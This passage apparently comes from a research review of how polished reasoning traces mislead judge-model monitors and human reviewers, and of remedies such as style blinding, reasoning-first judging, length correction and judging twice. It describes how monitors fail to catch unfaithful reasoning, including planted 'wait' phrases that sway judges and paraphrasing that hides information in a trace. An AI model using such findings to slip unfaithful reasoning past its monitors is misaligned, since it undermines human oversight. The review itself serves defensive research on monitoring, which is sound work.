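Each gap is the faithful trace's value minus the unfaithful trace's value, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Treatment | Evidence gap | Polish gap | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 36% |
| Polish equalised | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| Polish equalised, evidence damaged | 0.2 | 0 | 56% |

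Even the damaging paraphrase helps in this example, but only because the unfaithful trace is always the more polished one. If the faithful trace were more polished, the judge would rank the pair correctly 96% of the time without any blinding. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the judge would be right 66% of the time without blinding. Clean blinding would still improve that accuracy, but the damaging paraphrase would reduce it. A paraphrase would have to preserve an evidence gap of about 0.59 just to match the 66%.

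Even clean blinding makes this judge do worse if the polished trace is the faithful one in more than about two-thirds of pairs. Whether to hide style therefore depends on the quality of the rewriting and on how reliably polish indicates faithfulness in the traces a monitor sees.

### Does the wording matter to the model itself?

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, paraphrased traces to test whether a model stores useful information in the exact wording of its trace, in a form that people cannot read. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A paraphraser that could not see the question reworded the first part of each trace, and the model continued from there and answered. The researchers did not paraphrase whole traces, because the last steps usually state the answer and the model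 would have repeated it.

Accuracy was nearly the same as with the original wording on almost all the tasks, so the benefit of reasoning did not seem to depend on the exact phrasing. But a paraphrase may lose something a monitor needs. In the paper's example, the original trace describes being waves as the only similarity between light and sound, and gives C as the answer. The paraphrase describes light and sound as waves that differ in many ways, and gives no answer. A model that continues from the paraphrase can still supply an answer, but a monitor can no longer check whether the original conclusion follows from the reasoning.

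The traces averaged only four sentences, and the experiment predates today's reasoning models, which developers train much more heavily to reason at length. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on current models before anyone relied on its result.

### Hiding who wrote an answer

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to stop judge models from favouring their own answers by replacing two words in those answers with synonyms. Each judge compared its own answer to a question about a long passage with another answer. Both answers came with a short justification, and only one was right.

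This small change helped when the judge's own answer was wrong. Mistral Small 24B, for example, chose the right answer 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. People who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality. But when Mahbub and Feng included the cases where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for only six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 percentage points, and fell for the other three, by up to 2.8. The synonyms apparently made those three judges less inclined to choose their own answers, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

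Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough change, which backfired. They had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often, and more often preferred them when those answers were wrong. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, judges favoured the one they agreed with. This is plausible, but the judge may also have weakened the competing answer while paraphrasing it, because that answer was correct and the judge disagreed with it. The human quality check covered the synonyms but not these paraphrases. Either explanation is a good reason not to let a judge paraphrase texts it will then compare.

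*Beyond the Surface* (2025) used a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, to restyle answers, and measured self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that much of the self-preference in such studies disappears with a corrected baseline. On one set of mathematics problems, the correction reduced measured self-preference from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Restyling may therefore have less real bias to remove than the original measurements suggest.

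Researchers can run rewritten code to check that it still does the same thing, but they can't check a paraphrased trace in ordinary language this way. Mahbub and Feng restyled the code in two judges' own faulty solutions and discarded the 2% of cases in which the output changed. Both judges' accuracy then rose or stayed the same against every competing model.

### Tidying up students' work

Mao and colleagues came closer to testing style by itself. They collected 224 handwritten exam solutions by high-school students, which experts had graded. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were off by two or more points for 28.7% of them, compared with 12.8% of model-written solutions. To test whether untidy writing caused the errors, the researchers took 72 student solutions that Gemini had badly misgraded and had a model rewrite them in textbook style. Gemini was still off by at least two points on 64 of them.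 Rewriting may not account for all of the improvement on the other eight, since grading the same text again might also have corrected some errors by chance.

Rough style was evidently not the main cause of the judge's mistakes, but the result is weaker evidence about whether polish hides faults. When Mao and colleagues analysed the judge's large errors, they often found that it had been too lenient, for example by giving credit after a calculation slip or overlooking a logical gap. Rewriting such a solution in textbook style adds polish, so there was little reason to expect a stricter grade. Rewriting everything in a plain or even clumsy style might have a different effect.

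The textbook style did not make the students' mistakes more predictable either. When the researchers rewrote the steps that contained errors, Qwen3-8B's perplexity on those steps rose from about 90 to 261, compared with about 17 for errors in model-written solutions. Two other models showed the same pattern. If judges favour predictable text, they may still treat traces differently even when the traces look uniform to a person.

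*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes a method that preserves the evidence in the student's text by leaving it unchanged. A model rewrites a known correct solution to match the student's style and order of steps, and the judge then looks for the error using both texts. The method requires a correct solution.

### Judging from a record or a list of claims

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing template blinding. It studies judges' preference for answers with source labels, citation markers and similar displays of evidence. On one set of questions, when two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with such a display 85.8% of the time.

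Telling judges to ignore presentation removed this preference, but the strictest instructions also made them ignore real differences. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 pairs in which both final answers were right. One answer had complete support, while the other displayed its sources but lacked or weakened a necessary step. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better-supported answer only 2% of the time and called almost all the other pairs ties.

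Zhao and colleagues then split the task into two calls. The first turned each answer into a record with fixed fields, including the final answer, the completeness of its support, any unsupported claims and any missing support. The second compared the records without seeing the original texts. With this method, five judges picked the better-supported answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. A simpler record that kept only what mattered for correctness could omit the difference in support between the answers, so the method depends on the choice of fields.

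However, the published figures imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also chosen the better-supported answer every time under an ordinary prompt. The records restored the accuracy lost under the strict prompt, but on these pairs they could not improve on the ordinary prompt. A separate comparison of four systems gives better evidence that the records reduce bias, because they shrank the advantage gained from displaying sources.

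The first call may also have done much of the judging. To fill in the field for missing support, a model has to look for the flaw while it can still see the original style, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If the style misleads that model, the second model won't be able to see the mistake from the record. The two calls also cost more than five times as much as a single judgement.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested a format close to a list of claims and dependencies. A model divided each mathematical proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and recorded which modules relied on which. It then checked each module separately, taking the results it relied on as given. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed only that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later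 step used this result as if it showed that all the nonzero members had the same sign. The checker detected the error when the two statements were isolated from the rest of the proof.

The method did better than a judge that read the original proofs, though not always by much. On 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors, a single run of the method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary judge, a difference of about three errors. The two methods' objections were correct about equally often. On 200 competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the one using modules raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

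Part of this benefit probably comes from checking short pieces one at a time. But a judge that read the whole rewritten proof in one call still did better than with the original, so the rewriting seems to help too. The full method also compared each rewritten proof with the original and corrected any discrepancies, and it did worse without this check. The researchers did not vary the polish of the original proofs, so the experiment cannot show whether the modules reduced fluency bias or just made the logic easier to follow.

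These experiments measured whether judges chose the right answer, graded accurately, noticed incomplete support or found errors in proofs. None asked monitors to judge whether a trace was faithful before and after its style was hidden. There is some evidence that restructuring a trace helps monitors judge step validity and groundedness, but no direct evidence that hiding its style helps them detect unfaithful reasoning.

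### Does the original style show through?

Blinding also fails if the monitor can still tell which traces were polished. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) examined a related question by training classifiers to identify which of five chatbots had written a response, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Version of the response | Author identified |
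|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Paraphrasing barely hid the author from Sun and colleagues' classifiers, but in *A Ship of Theseus* it often caused classifiers to name the wrong author. The difference may be that Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on paraphrased text, which let the classifiers learn whatever clues remained. Asking chatbots to write briefly or without formatting didn't hide them much better. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% with a length limit and to 91.4% with plain text.

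Some of the remaining clues must lie in the content, such as which points a model makes and how much detail it gives. Blinding can leave these in, because it only needs to hide whether a trace was rough or polished. That may be easier than hiding the author, and a judge may not use every clue that a trained classifier can find. Still, only summarising did much to hide the author, and summaries also leave out the most evidence.

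### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would combine the rough-versus-polished experiment with planted faults, using the following steps.

1. Collect sound traces and traces with known faults. Some should contain an invalid step, a missing step or an invented fact. Others should come from hint tests in which the model changed its answer, and should mention the hint but deny relying on it.
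2. Write rough and polished versions of each trace that make the same claims.
3. Put both versions through each blinding procedure. As a control, also have the same model rewrite them without changing how rough or polished they are.
4. Ask monitors separately about the answer, the steps, the support and the faithfulness of each version.

Hiding a trace's style works if it narrows the gap in acceptance between polished and rough versions without reducing the monitor's sensitivity. A control rewrite that keeps the style shows whether any loss of sensitivity comes from the rewriting or from hiding the style. If monitors do worse on both kinds of rewritten trace, the rewriter is probably damaging the evidence.

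Someone who knows where each fault is should also check that it survives. Suppose that a monitor flags 80% of faulty traces and 10% of sound ones, and that the rewriter silently repairs one fault in five. The monitor will then flag only 66% of the traces that were originally faulty:

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%

The false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 34%, although the monitor judges the text it is given as well as before.

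To check that the style is hidden, researchers could train a classifier on the blinded traces to guess which were originally polished. Accuracy close to 50% would mean that little of the original difference remains. Training the classifier only on the original traces could make the blinding look better than it is, as the results of Sun and colleagues suggest.

A test of blinding must use faults hard enough that the monitor makes some mistakes without it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a GPT-5.4 monitor that also had the correct answers classified all 22 hint cases correctly, so no blinding procedure could have improved its accuracy on them.

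The experiment would also have to be fairly large, because changes of style alone have typically shifted judges' verdicts by only about 4 to 11 percentage points. If acceptance rates are near 50% and verdicts are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias at the usual 5% significance level requires about 390 verdicts on each version. Showing that blinding removes the bias requires about 780 verdicts on each version before blinding and another 780 on each after. Using the same traces throughout should reduce these numbers.

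Pairs like trace D and an honest calculation with the same text would make a useful final control. No monitor should be able to tell them apart, with or without blinding. If monitors seem to do so, something else in the experiment is revealing which is which.

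## What else reduces the bias in judge models and in human reviewers?

Unlike style blinding, which changes the trace itself, other remedies change how the monitor reads the trace or correct its verdict afterwards. They can't delete evidence from the trace, but most of them depend on the monitor not being swayed by polished writing that it can still see.

### Telling the judge what to ignore

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Wang and colleagues tried two instructions on the judges in their THEATER benchmark. The targeted prompt told judges to examine all the evidence before deciding, check that each step follows, and look past elaborate but empty reasoning. The self-reflection prompt told them to pause and check whether superficial features were influencing them or they were taking shortcuts. The researchers used 100 pairs of options from each of two datasets, a set of chemistry questions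 and Truthy-DPO. The table shows average accuracy in selected tests, including the largest gain and the largest loss.

| Dataset, judges and planted text | No remedy | Targeted prompt | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, reasoning models, repeated "wait" | 77% | 86% | 87% |
| Chemistry, standard models, repeated "wait" | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| Truthy-DPO, reasoning models, "on the second thought" | 69% | 64% | 61% |
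| Truthy-DPO, standard models, "on the second thought" | 50% | 55% | 52% |
| Truthy-DPO, standard models, reflection favouring the wrong option | 56% | 44% | 56% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the 10-point gain from self-reflection on chemistry and the 8-point loss on Truthy-DPO. Eight of the ten reasoning models improved on chemistry, but the loss on Truthy-DPO comes from one model, o1-mini, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 20%. The other nine averaged about 65% with or without the self-reflection prompt. o1-mini's 99% is suspicious because no other model scored above 78% without the prompt. The right option always came first in this test, so a judge that always picked the first option would have scored close to 100%.

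The last row of the table is better evidence that a warning can do harm. The targeted prompt lowered the accuracy of six of the seven standard models in a test where Wang and colleagues varied the order of the options.

Even the gain on chemistry may have little to do with resisting the planted phrases. The self-reflection prompt may just have made the judges reason more carefully about the chemistry. With it, the reasoning models scored 87% on pairs with planted text, well above the 76% the paper reports for reasoning models on clean pairs without a prompt. This comparison is rough because the paper's averages don't fully agree with each other. Testing the prompt on clean pairs would settle the question, but the researchers tried the prompts only on pairs with planted text.

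Stricter instructions can also make judges ignore real differences in support, as Zhao and colleagues found.

### Letting the judge reason first

The judges in Tu and colleagues' study had to answer in one word. A judge that can reason before it rules might notice a bad step in a smooth trace. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this by running the same small Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. The judges chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is known to be better, and saw every pair in both orders. The researchers also tried several other kinds of help with thinking turned off. The table gives averages over four categories for the largest judge, with four billion parameters.

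| Help given to the judge | Accuracy | Compute, relative to no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Combining several verdicts | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven solved examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| A scoring guide for the task | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| A reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning first | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Having the model reason before judging gave the largest gain and took less than twice the compute. The main exception was safety, where a detailed scoring guide raised accuracy to 95.3% and reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. Judging a refusal depends largely on knowing the policy, which the guide stated. Reasoning also did not help enough when the judge was too weak. On the hardest chat comparisons, the smallest model scored 44.5% without reasoning and 46.6% with it, both worse than guessing.

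Jayarao and colleagues then tested for bias by having another model make the worse answer in each pair wordier. The four-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts 74% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. When the researchers instead added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the figures were 87% without reasoning and 92% with it. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, but together with the higher accuracy, these results suggest that reasoning helps.

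THEATER seems to show the opposite. Wang and colleagues report that when they planted signs of reflection, standard models kept their original verdicts about 10 percentage points more often than reasoning models. Three differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

Jayarao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while Wang and colleagues compared different models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-32B was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B but changed its verdict more often. These two models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before giving a verdict, so reasoning may not be the cause.

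The planted text also differed. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me think" resemble what a reasoning model writes, and Wang and colleagues found cases in which a judge copied planted arguments almost word for word into its own trace. Reasoning might therefore protect a judge against wordiness and claims of popularity but make it more easily swayed by text that imitates its own thinking, which would be a serious weakness in a monitor whose job is to read reasoning traces.

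Finally, THEATER's measure of robustness counts every changed verdict, but some verdicts would change if the judge saw the same prompt again. A judge that first writes a long trace has more chances to reach a different verdict. Wang and colleagues don't report how often verdicts changed without planted text. Random changes would explain why the reasoning models' extra changes seldom lowered their accuracy further.

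Jayarao and colleagues' comparison is therefore the better evidence on reasoning itself, although they used small judges and ordinary answers, not traces. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) comes closer to a monitor's task. Judges read another model's reasoning about a multiple-choice question, with the final answer removed. They had to work through the problem themselves before saying whether the other model's reasoning was accurate and sufficient. Their discrimination, J, ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 depending on the judge and the subject. J is conventionally the share of good reasoning a judge accepts minus the share of bad reasoning it accepts. If two judges each accepted 85% of good reasoning, the one with a J of 0.67 would accept 18% of bad reasoning and the one with a J of 0.09 would accept 76%.

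Reasoning before giving a verdict evidently does not guarantee good judgement, though we can't tell how these judges would have done without it. They could also already see the other model's reasoning when they began their own, so they could have repeated its mistake. Making the judge solve the problem before it sees the trace would prevent this.

### Correcting for length

If a judge favours long answers, one can try to subtract the preference afterwards. The makers of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge model prefers their answers to a baseline's, introduced a correction of this kind in 2024. In its simplest form, it fits a regression to many verdicts:

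log odds that the judge prefers A to B = θ + β × (length of A − length of B)

Here β measures how much extra length helps an answer, and θ is what remains when the two lengths are equal. Suppose that θ is 0.35 and β is 0.5 for each extra 100 words. If A's answers are 100 words longer than B's, the judge prefers them 70% of the time:

1 / (1 + e^−(0.35 + 0.5)) ≈ 0.70

Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of 59% for answers of equal length. An analyst can add terms for headings, confident wording or how predictable each text is to the judge.

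The correction is too large when longer answers really are better. Suppose only 0.2 of the 0.5 is bias, and the other 0.3 comes from longer answers containing more correct steps. Removing only the bias would leave A with a preference rate of 66%, so the estimate of 59% is too low. The regression cannot separate the two parts, because both appear in the data as a link between length and approval.

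If there is an answer key, adding a term for correctness helps, because β then measures the effect of length among equally correct answers. But an answer key doesn't capture differences in the quality of the steps. It is more reliable to estimate β from an experiment that pads answers without changing their content, then apply that value to ordinary answers.

Length correction was designed for rankings, where errors on single answers can average out, but a monitor has to judge one trace at a time. It could subtract the estimated length bonus from each trace's score, which amounts to applying a stricter threshold to longer traces. This can undo leniency, but it would restore lost sensitivity only if length had caused the errors, including those Claude Sonnet 4.5 made on DeepSeek-V3.1's traces.

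A different correction estimates the share of traces that are good from the share that a biased judge passes:

share that are good = (pass rate − false acceptance rate) / J

The correction requires a sample with known answers to measure the judge's error rates, and it becomes unreliable when J is small. In Tu and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-8B had a J of about 0.35 when it saw only the answers and 0.10 when it also saw the traces. Misleading traces therefore make the judge's mistakes harder to correct as well as more common, because an error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate would move the estimate by about 3 points without traces and 10 points with them.

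### Judging twice

Another option is to ask the judge for a verdict on the answer alone, then ask again with the trace. If the judge rejects the answer at first but accepts it after reading the trace, someone should check whether the trace gives good reasons for the change. Howe and Carroll counted such changes to measure how much motivated reasoning misled a small monitor.

Tu and colleagues did not test this rule as a remedy, but they published how often judges changed their verdicts, which allows an estimate of what the rule would have caught. The table gives this estimate for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers and traces.

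| | Factual questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that switched to acceptance | 34–38% | 25% |
| Share of those switches that were wrong answers | at least 90% | 12% |
| Wrong answers accepted with the trace | 86% | 87% |
| Wrong answers accepted both times | 41% | 37% |

If every check gave the right result, the rule would cut the false acceptance rate by more than half on both kinds of question. The remaining errors are answers that the judge accepted from the start, which the rule can't catch.

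When Qwen3-8B read the trace and accepted an answer it had first rejected, its change of mind was almost no evidence that the answer was right. Of the factual answers it rejected at first, 91% were wrong. Of those it then accepted, at least 90% were wrong. In mathematics, the corresponding figures are 14% and 12%.

Judging twice should be most useful when a strong model's traces mislead a strong judge. For GPT-4o judging DeepSeek-V3.1's factual answers, checking every switched verdict would cut the false acceptance rate from 87% to at most 17%, because a wrong answer can pass both rounds only if it passes the first. Checking would catch much less for a judge such as Claude reading Qwen3-8B's traces. Only 0.6% of all the factual answers were wrong ones that Claude rejected at first and accepted after reading the trace.

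Some switches in verdict will be random, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. The method also works only when the judge can reach a first verdict without the trace. This is possible for answers and completed actions, but not when a monitor is deciding whether the trace itself is faithful.

### Asking people to answer first

People can do something similar by answering a question themselves before they see the AI's reasoning. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues ran a study with 199 participants on such "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they rely on an AI. These features reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The features also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for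 cognition") more than they helped others.

Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users for their own answer first, but did not test this in their study of reasoning traces. The method probably works only if the reader has some chance of solving the problem. The participants in Palod and colleagues' study mostly could not solve the entrance-exam questions, so their first answers would often have been guesses, which are a poor standard for judging the trace.

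Warnings are easier to add than a compulsory first answer. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) found that warning people about the illusory truth effect reduced it but did not remove it. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) had people judge whether statements were true on first seeing them, instead of rating how interesting the statements were. This prevented repetition from making false statements more believable later, but only when people already had the relevant knowledge. A reviewer who is told to check each claim as it appears may therefore resist the effect of repetition in a familiar subject but remain vulnerable in an unfamiliar one. These experiments used short statements rather than long reasoning traces.

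### Tools for inspecting a trace

A tool can also make checking easier by drawing the structure of an argument or marking suspect steps. The most informative experiment, reported in *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared reasoning laid out as a graph with the same reasoning as organised text. The graph linked each conclusion to the premises for and against it, and readers could open a node to see its full text. Of the 204 participants, 107 were given verbal logic problems and 97 visual pattern puzzles. Each person worked on 15 problems, and in five of them the AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer.

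| Effect of showing a graph instead of text | Verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Following the AI's wrong answers | 14 points less often | no clear change |
| Correcting the AI's wrong answers | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejecting the AI's right answers | no clear change | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Reported workload | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |

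In both cases, people were more satisfied with the format that made them less accurate, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings would have chosen the worse one both times.

Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a graph helps when its structure matches the problem. In a verbal logic problem, readers can follow each link to check whether the conclusion holds. In a visual puzzle, they have to translate shapes into abstract statements and back, and the graph gives them a pleasant sense that someone has broken the problem down. The benefit on verbal problems came from the hard questions, where people followed wrong answers 20 percentage points less often. It seemed to be concentrated among people with a high need for cognition. Across both kinds of problem, these people also became more likely to reject right answers.

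Everyone in the study answered before seeing the reasoning and could then revise their answer. The results therefore show the effect of adding a graph when people answer first, but not whether answering first helped.

The evidence for splitting a trace into self-contained steps is less encouraging. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave 80 people solutions to four school-level word problems, two of them wrong. Some people saw ordinary traces, and others saw traces in which each step stated its goal, premises and result, with links to earlier steps. People found the structured traces easier to use and more useful. But those who saw them judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary traces, and the difference was not statistically significant.

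In Schröppel's data, only 13 of the 37 people with structured traces spotted at least one of the wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces. This gap falls just short of statistical significance in a simple test (p ≈ 0.06). The structured traces were about three times as long because each step had to repeat its context, and the extra length may have cancelled out any benefit of the layout.

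Other tools have helped people understand a trace without making their verdicts more accurate. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) had 18 people read traces as plain text or in two interactive displays that grouped the steps into phases and summarised each one. With the displays, people wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy, and one display significantly reduced the effort they reported. But they were no better at judging whether the answer was correct, and were right in 17 of 18 cases with plain text and in 17 and 16 with the two displays. The problems were easy, so there was little room to improve.

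The median rating of how logical the reasoning was rose from 4 out of 5 for plain text to 5 for one of the displays, although the underlying trace was the same. With so few people this may be chance, but it is what we would expect if a tidy display makes reasoning seem sounder. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) had 18 graduate students compare a graph of several models' reasoning with two other formats, one based on votes and one on debate. They answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with the graph and with the votes, and 79% with the debate.

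A tool that marks suspect steps gives readers new information rather than a new layout. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* looks up factual claims on the web and translates steps into formal logic so a program can check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A step with even a small unstated leap fails the logic check, which could be valuable because both people and judge models tend to overlook missing steps.

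The system also shows where an error came from. One participant, a doctoral student in machine learning, used it to trace a wrong answer about a baseball player's statistics. The model had first written that it was unsure of the figures, then restated them as fact without finding new evidence. A reader who saw only the later version would have had no reason to doubt it.

The 16 people who tried the system rated it 6.25 out of 7 for finding errors. But the researchers did not compare the users' accuracy with that of people reading plain text, so the rating is evidence only that users were satisfied.

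### Time, compute and rejected answers

False alarms are the main drawback of marking suspect steps. On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the system in *When the Chain Breaks* found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. For every ten real errors, it would flag about eight of them and 18 correct sentences. Asking GPT-5 about each sentence would find between six and seven of the errors and flag about nine correct sentences. The system therefore catches one or two more errors than GPT-5 but raises about nine more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the flagged sentences carefully.

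Judging twice uses little extra compute, since the first pass covers only the question and the answer. Automatically rejecting every answer that the judge accepts only on the second pass would also take little compute, but in school mathematics it would raise the share of right answers that Qwen3-8B rejects from under 1% to 24%. Sending those answers to a stronger judge or a person instead avoids this, provided that the checker does not make the same mistakes.

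The price of those checks varies with the questions. On factual questions, someone would make at most 1.1 checks for each wrong answer caught. In mathematics, where nearly all the answers were right, it would take 8.4:

25.2% of answers checked / 3.0% of answers caught = 8.4

The rule is therefore worth using in mathematics only if letting a wrong answer through is at least 8.4 times as bad as having to do a check. That could easily be true for a monitor that guards against serious misconduct, but it might not be for homework help.

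Reasoning before giving a verdict nearly doubled the cost of running Jayarao and colleagues' largest judge, which would add up for a judge that reads tens of millions of traces. A developer could save money by having a cheap judge read every trace and a reasoning judge read only those the cheap judge flags. If the reasoning judge also read a random sample of the accepted traces, the developer could estimate how often the cheap judge wrongly clears one.

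For human reviewers, the main drawback is the added effort. People using ReTrace did not finish significantly faster, perhaps because clicking through the display took up the time they saved on reading. Participants reported a higher workload with graphs in both of Wang, Ma and colleagues' tasks. Cognitive forcing reduced people's overreliance on a system but also made them like it less. Reviewers may well turn off such a feature if they can, so answering first is more practical as a fixed rule for paid reviewers than as an option for ordinary users.
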